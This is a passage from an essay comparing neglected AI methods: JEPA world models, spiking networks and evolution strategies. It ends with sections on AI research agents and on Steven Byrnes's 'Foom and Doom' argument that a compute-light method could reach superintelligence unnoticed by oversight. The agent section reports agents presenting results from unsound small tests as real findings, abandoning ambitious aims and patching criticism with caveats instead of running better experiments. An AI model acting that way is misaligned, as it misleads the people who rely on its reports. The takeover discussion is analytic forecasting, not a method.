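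The best evidence is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In two laboratories where none of its training data was recorded, it picked up objects and put them elsewhere in 65–80% of attempts. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a model that predicts pixels.

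JEPA remains a minority approach, but it no longer counts as neglected. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in early 2026.

It is also hard to say what input JEPAs lack. Video is abundant, and the larger versions of V-JEPA 2 ran without trouble on ordinary chips because the model consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Making the model larger and giving it more video each improved its average accuracy on six recognition tasks by only one or two points. It cannot yet plan long tasks without a picture of each intermediate goal. Solving that seems to require a new idea, so the second step gives no date. The important comparison for the third step would be to train JEPAs and pixel-predicting models on the same video at several sizes, and then have both control the same robots.

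The weakest point is LeCun's claim that what AI lacks is a way to learn good representations from unlabelled data. He held much the same view in 2008, when he was right about the architecture of convolutional networks but wrong about what they lacked, which turned out to be labelled photographs and faster chips. JEPA could likewise prove useful for robots, while better-funded work on pixel prediction solves the same problems by using far more computation.

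### Spiking networks on neuromorphic chips

A unit in a spiking network stays silent until its accumulated input passes a threshold, and then sends out a single pulse, rather as a nerve cell does:

v_t = λ v_(t−1) + Σ w_i s_i

The s values are 1 for inputs that have just fired and 0 for the rest, and λ is slightly below 1, so the stored value v leaks away. When v passes the threshold, the unit fires and v resets. Because a pulse is always 1, the chip adds weights without multiplying, and it does nothing for silent inputs. Training is difficult because a small change in a weight usually changes no pulse, so the derivative is zero. Researchers work around this by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve during backpropagation.

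The case for spiking networks is that they save energy. If a network runs for T time steps and a fraction r of its units fire at each step:

energy relative to an ordinary network = T × r × (energy of an addition) ÷ (energy of a multiply-add)

Papers in the field often use energy figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford published in 2014, 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiply-add. With four steps and 20% of units firing, the spiking network then uses about a sixth of the conventional network's energy. But these figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, which hardly anyone uses to run a trained network. With 8-bit multiplication, Horowitz's figures are about 0.1 and 0.3 picojoules, and the spiking network uses more than a quarter of the energy.

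Moving the weights takes more energy than the arithmetic. In this example, a spiking network looks up each weight 0.8 times per input on average. An ordinary network looks up each weight at most once per input, and far less often when it reuses the weight at hundreds of positions or across many inputs processed together. The spiking network's energy saving can therefore easily disappear unless the weights are stored right beside the units that use them. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 store them this way, but this limits the size of the network that fits on one chip.

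Accuracy is no longer the main objection to spiking networks. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2025 that a spiking transformer with 173 million weights classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about as well as an ordinary transformer of that size. The same group released spiking language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights that September. But it made them by converting an existing conventional model and ran them on graphics processors, so they are weak evidence about training from scratch or about neuromorphic chips. Early in 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. They estimated that it would run up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small Nvidia processor and use half the energy. These estimates were preliminary, and the model passed graded values between units instead of simple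 pulses.

Spiking networks are unpopular with the companies that build large models, but thousands of researchers work on them, so they are only moderately neglected. They still lack a suitable chip that people can buy in quantity. Developing one is already affordable. Unconventional AI, a start-up that wants to build computers as efficient as the brain, raised $475 million in December 2025, several times Hooker's estimate for developing a chip. If designers start now, fair tests at large scale should be possible by about 2029.

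The method's whole appeal is that it saves energy, but this is also the weak point in the case for it. Ordinary chips keep getting more efficient, and they can get the useful half of the idea by skipping zeros and using fewer bits. If efficiency doubles every two years, a threefold advantage is worth about three years of progress, which is barely longer than it takes to develop a chip. Small battery-powered sensors, which detect nothing most of the time, seem much more likely to benefit than large models.

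### Evolution strategies without backpropagation

An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, changes the weights of each copy slightly at random, scores the copies, and moves the original towards the changes that did well:

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ F_i ε_i

Here θ is the list of weights, ε_i is the random change to copy i, F_i is that copy's score (usually measured relative to the average), n is the number of copies, σ sets the size of the changes, and α sets the size of the step. The method only needs to run the network forwards, and it works even if the score has no derivative. The computers need to exchange only the scores, since each can regenerate the others' random changes.

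The classic objection is that random guessing is hopeless with many weights. A sample of n random directions among d weights captures only about n/d of the squared length of the true gradient. With a billion weights and 30 copies of the network, each testing one direction, that fraction is three in a hundred million. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient using about as much compute as three forward passes.

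In September 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant's AI laboratory nevertheless fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using just 30 copies, and beat the usual reinforcement learning methods on an arithmetic puzzle. This probably worked because a trained model needs to change in only a few important ways to learn a new task, so the effective d is far smaller than the number of weights. Two months later a group led from Oxford removed much of the computation. A program normally needs 16.8 million random numbers to randomly alter a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. The group instead multiplied two random lists of 4,096 numbers each, which takes only 8,192, and reached up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

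They also trained a small language model from scratch this way, using only 8-bit whole numbers and populations as large as 262,144. The training worked, but the model was far worse than one trained the ordinary way. Another group reported in January 2026 that evolution strategies came close to reinforcement learning on mathematical problems with similar compute, but caused the models to lose more of what they had already learned.

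Of the three candidates, evolution strategies were the most neglected until late 2025, and they still have few researchers and little dedicated funding. Their missing input is also the clearest, since they need inexpensive forward passes. Companies are buying enormous numbers of chips to run finished language models, and every improvement in those chips also helps evolution strategies, much as chips built for video games once helped convolutional networks. The method runs at almost full speed on existing chips, so poor tools would not explain a failure.

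Its main weakness is that it may solve a problem few people have. Backpropagation is hard to beat where derivatives exist, and the n/d argument still applies to training from scratch. The promising uses are in fine-tuning, especially when the score arrives only at the end of a long task. A test at three model sizes with equal computing time would cost little and could be done within a year.

| Bet, to be settled by the end of 2032 | Result that would end it early | Test again | Chance |
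|---|---|---|---|
| JEPAs become a standard way to control robots | Pixel-predicting models do as well with equal video and compute at three sizes | 2028 | 20% |
| Large models commonly run as spiking networks | A purpose-built chip saves less than half the energy of an 8-bit network on an ordinary chip of the same year | 2029 | 3% |
| A leading developer uses evolution strategies for a main stage of training | Reinforcement learning does better at three sizes, and its lead does not shrink | 2027 | 15% |

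These probabilities are judgements that start from a low base rate, for the reasons given in the base-rate calculation. JEPA gets the highest figure partly because it is the least neglected. For someone with a small budget, evolution strategies are the best of the three to test, because the test costs little and others are already paying for the missing input.

### Retesting by AI agents

AI agents might make such tests so cheap that nobody has to choose which ones to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried agents on harder work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS (the conference formerly called NIPS) and gave each to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and money for graphics processors. The agents did all the engineering without human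 help. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed sensible directions, close to those the human authors had taken, but their work was rejected because they tested these directions on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented the failures as real findings. Judging convolutional networks on thirty photographs per category was the same mistake. An agent that tested a neglected method this way would add another failure from an unsound test to the method's record and give people a new reason to ignore it.

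Both agents also abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left over half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to the text but ran few better experiments. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own approach to defend and knew that a machine had done the work. Newer models may also do better. Kirgis and colleagues have released what they can of the material so that others can judge. Their survey of other trials shows agents beating human baselines when the goal is a fixed number, such as the time needed to train a small language model.

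A retest that follows the six steps falls between the two kinds of work. If a person names the missing input, chooses the data and writes down the result that would end the bet, an agent can write fast code, tune both methods equally and train them at several sizes. Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 postal-code network himself, and an agent could now do much of that work. Checking the results is the most demanding part. A hundred retests at $3,000 each would cost $300,000 in model fees, and two days of expert review for each would take 200 working days, nearly a year of one specialist's time. At a base rate of 2%, the retests would find about two methods worth having, provided the agents did not miss them.

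No published project seems to have had agents work through a list of abandoned methods. The closest efforts start from the dominant method. In Karpathy's Autoresearch, for example, an agent repeatedly changes the training program of a small transformer and keeps the changes that help. This will improve the transformer but is unlikely to revive an abandoned alternative.

### Could an obscure method suddenly overtake language models?

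Some people who worry about AI safety think that a neglected method could be dangerous as well as useful. In *Foom and Doom 1*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues roughly as follows:

1. The human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, so a much better method than today's must exist.
2. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, and will not reach superintelligence however large they become.
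3. The better method will need very little computation, perhaps a thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022.
4. Once it does anything impressive that language models cannot, at most about 30 person-years of work will separate it from superintelligence.

He concludes that the change could take two years or less and happen in a small group that hardly anyone is watching. Rules for monitoring giant data centres would not catch it, and safety researchers would have to finish preparing while the method still looked irrelevant. He guesses that the change is 5 to 25 years away.

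The third step makes the argument alarming. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 40,000 times what AlexNet used. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, about 80 chips could do that much computation in a month, and thousands of organisations could afford that.

Byrnes notes that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, and that today's kind of language model went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. A sceptic can choose other dates and point out that some forty years passed between the first descriptions of modern backpropagation, around 1970, and AlexNet.

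In the most detailed reply, a comment on the post, the commenter expects weaker versions of any new method to come first and people to combine them with language models, so that progress looks fairly continuous. The commenter also expects the first version that does something important to be inefficient and need a large cluster. Somebody with far more chips would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. On this view, the change takes from six months to a few years, possibly a decade. The argument does not depend on language models reaching superintelligence.

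Byrnes answers that the weaker versions will exist but attract no attention, because language models will already be better at everything they can do. The two sides disagree mainly about how much work remains after the first impressive result. Another commenter adds that evolution improves brains by small steps, each useful in itself, so a partial version of the brain's algorithm would probably still be useful. A third objects that someone copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place.

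Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post by Scott Alexander, takes a different line. Alexander thinks that the best forecast extends the present progress of language models, even if they eventually need a replacement. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about as long again:

chance of lasting at least t more years = a / (a + t)

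The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He expects that when language models stop improving, companies will try existing proposals and build on them.

The formula depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and gets a median of sixteen years. Dating it to LeCun's 1989 network would give thirty-seven. The history of convolutional networks is also evidence against the idea that rich companies try every method available to them. Microsoft had the method, the money and the graphics code by 2006 but did not try the method on a million photographs. Companies today have a much stronger motive to look for neglected methods, though.

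Measurements of algorithmic progress give both sides a little support. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes begins with three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. He suspects that this steady trend reflects features peculiar to language models, and the finding that two changes account for most of the gain supports his view that progress can come in a few large jumps. But the largest jump, the transformer, gave the biggest advantage to people with the most compute, the opposite of what his third step requires. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes that such gains can support an argument either for or against an explosion of progress driven by software alone, depending on one's other assumptions.

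The history of convolutional networks supports Byrnes's claim about how surprised a field can be. Three people built AlexNet with two gaming cards, and within two years of its win in the ImageNet contest, nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to convolutional networks. The history does not support his other claims. By the time AlexNet won, weaker versions had been reading checks for sixteen years and had beaten people at recognizing traffic signs the year before. People did combine them with support vector machines, as LeCun's group did on the NORB images of toys. AlexNet needed millions of times more compute than its ancestor. After it won, thousands of researchers took three more years to bring the contest's error from 15% down to below 4%, which was far more than 30 person-years of work.

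Multiplying three guesses gives a rough probability for Byrnes's scenario. If there is a 30% chance that a new method overtakes language models within ten years, a 20% chance that such a method needs as little computation as he expects, and a 50% chance that it would then go from impressive to superintelligent within two years, the probability is 3%. Anyone persuaded by his argument from the cortex would raise the second figure considerably. Even 3% would justify some preparation, given what he thinks is at stake.

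The third and fifth steps of the procedure also apply to this dispute. Byrnes will have been wrong about the speed if a brain-like method first outperforms language models on a cluster of thousands of chips, and then takes several years and a large industry to improve. If a small laboratory publishes a method that learns new skills with a hundredth of the usual computation, and its lead over language models grows at each size tested, that would be early evidence against his critics.
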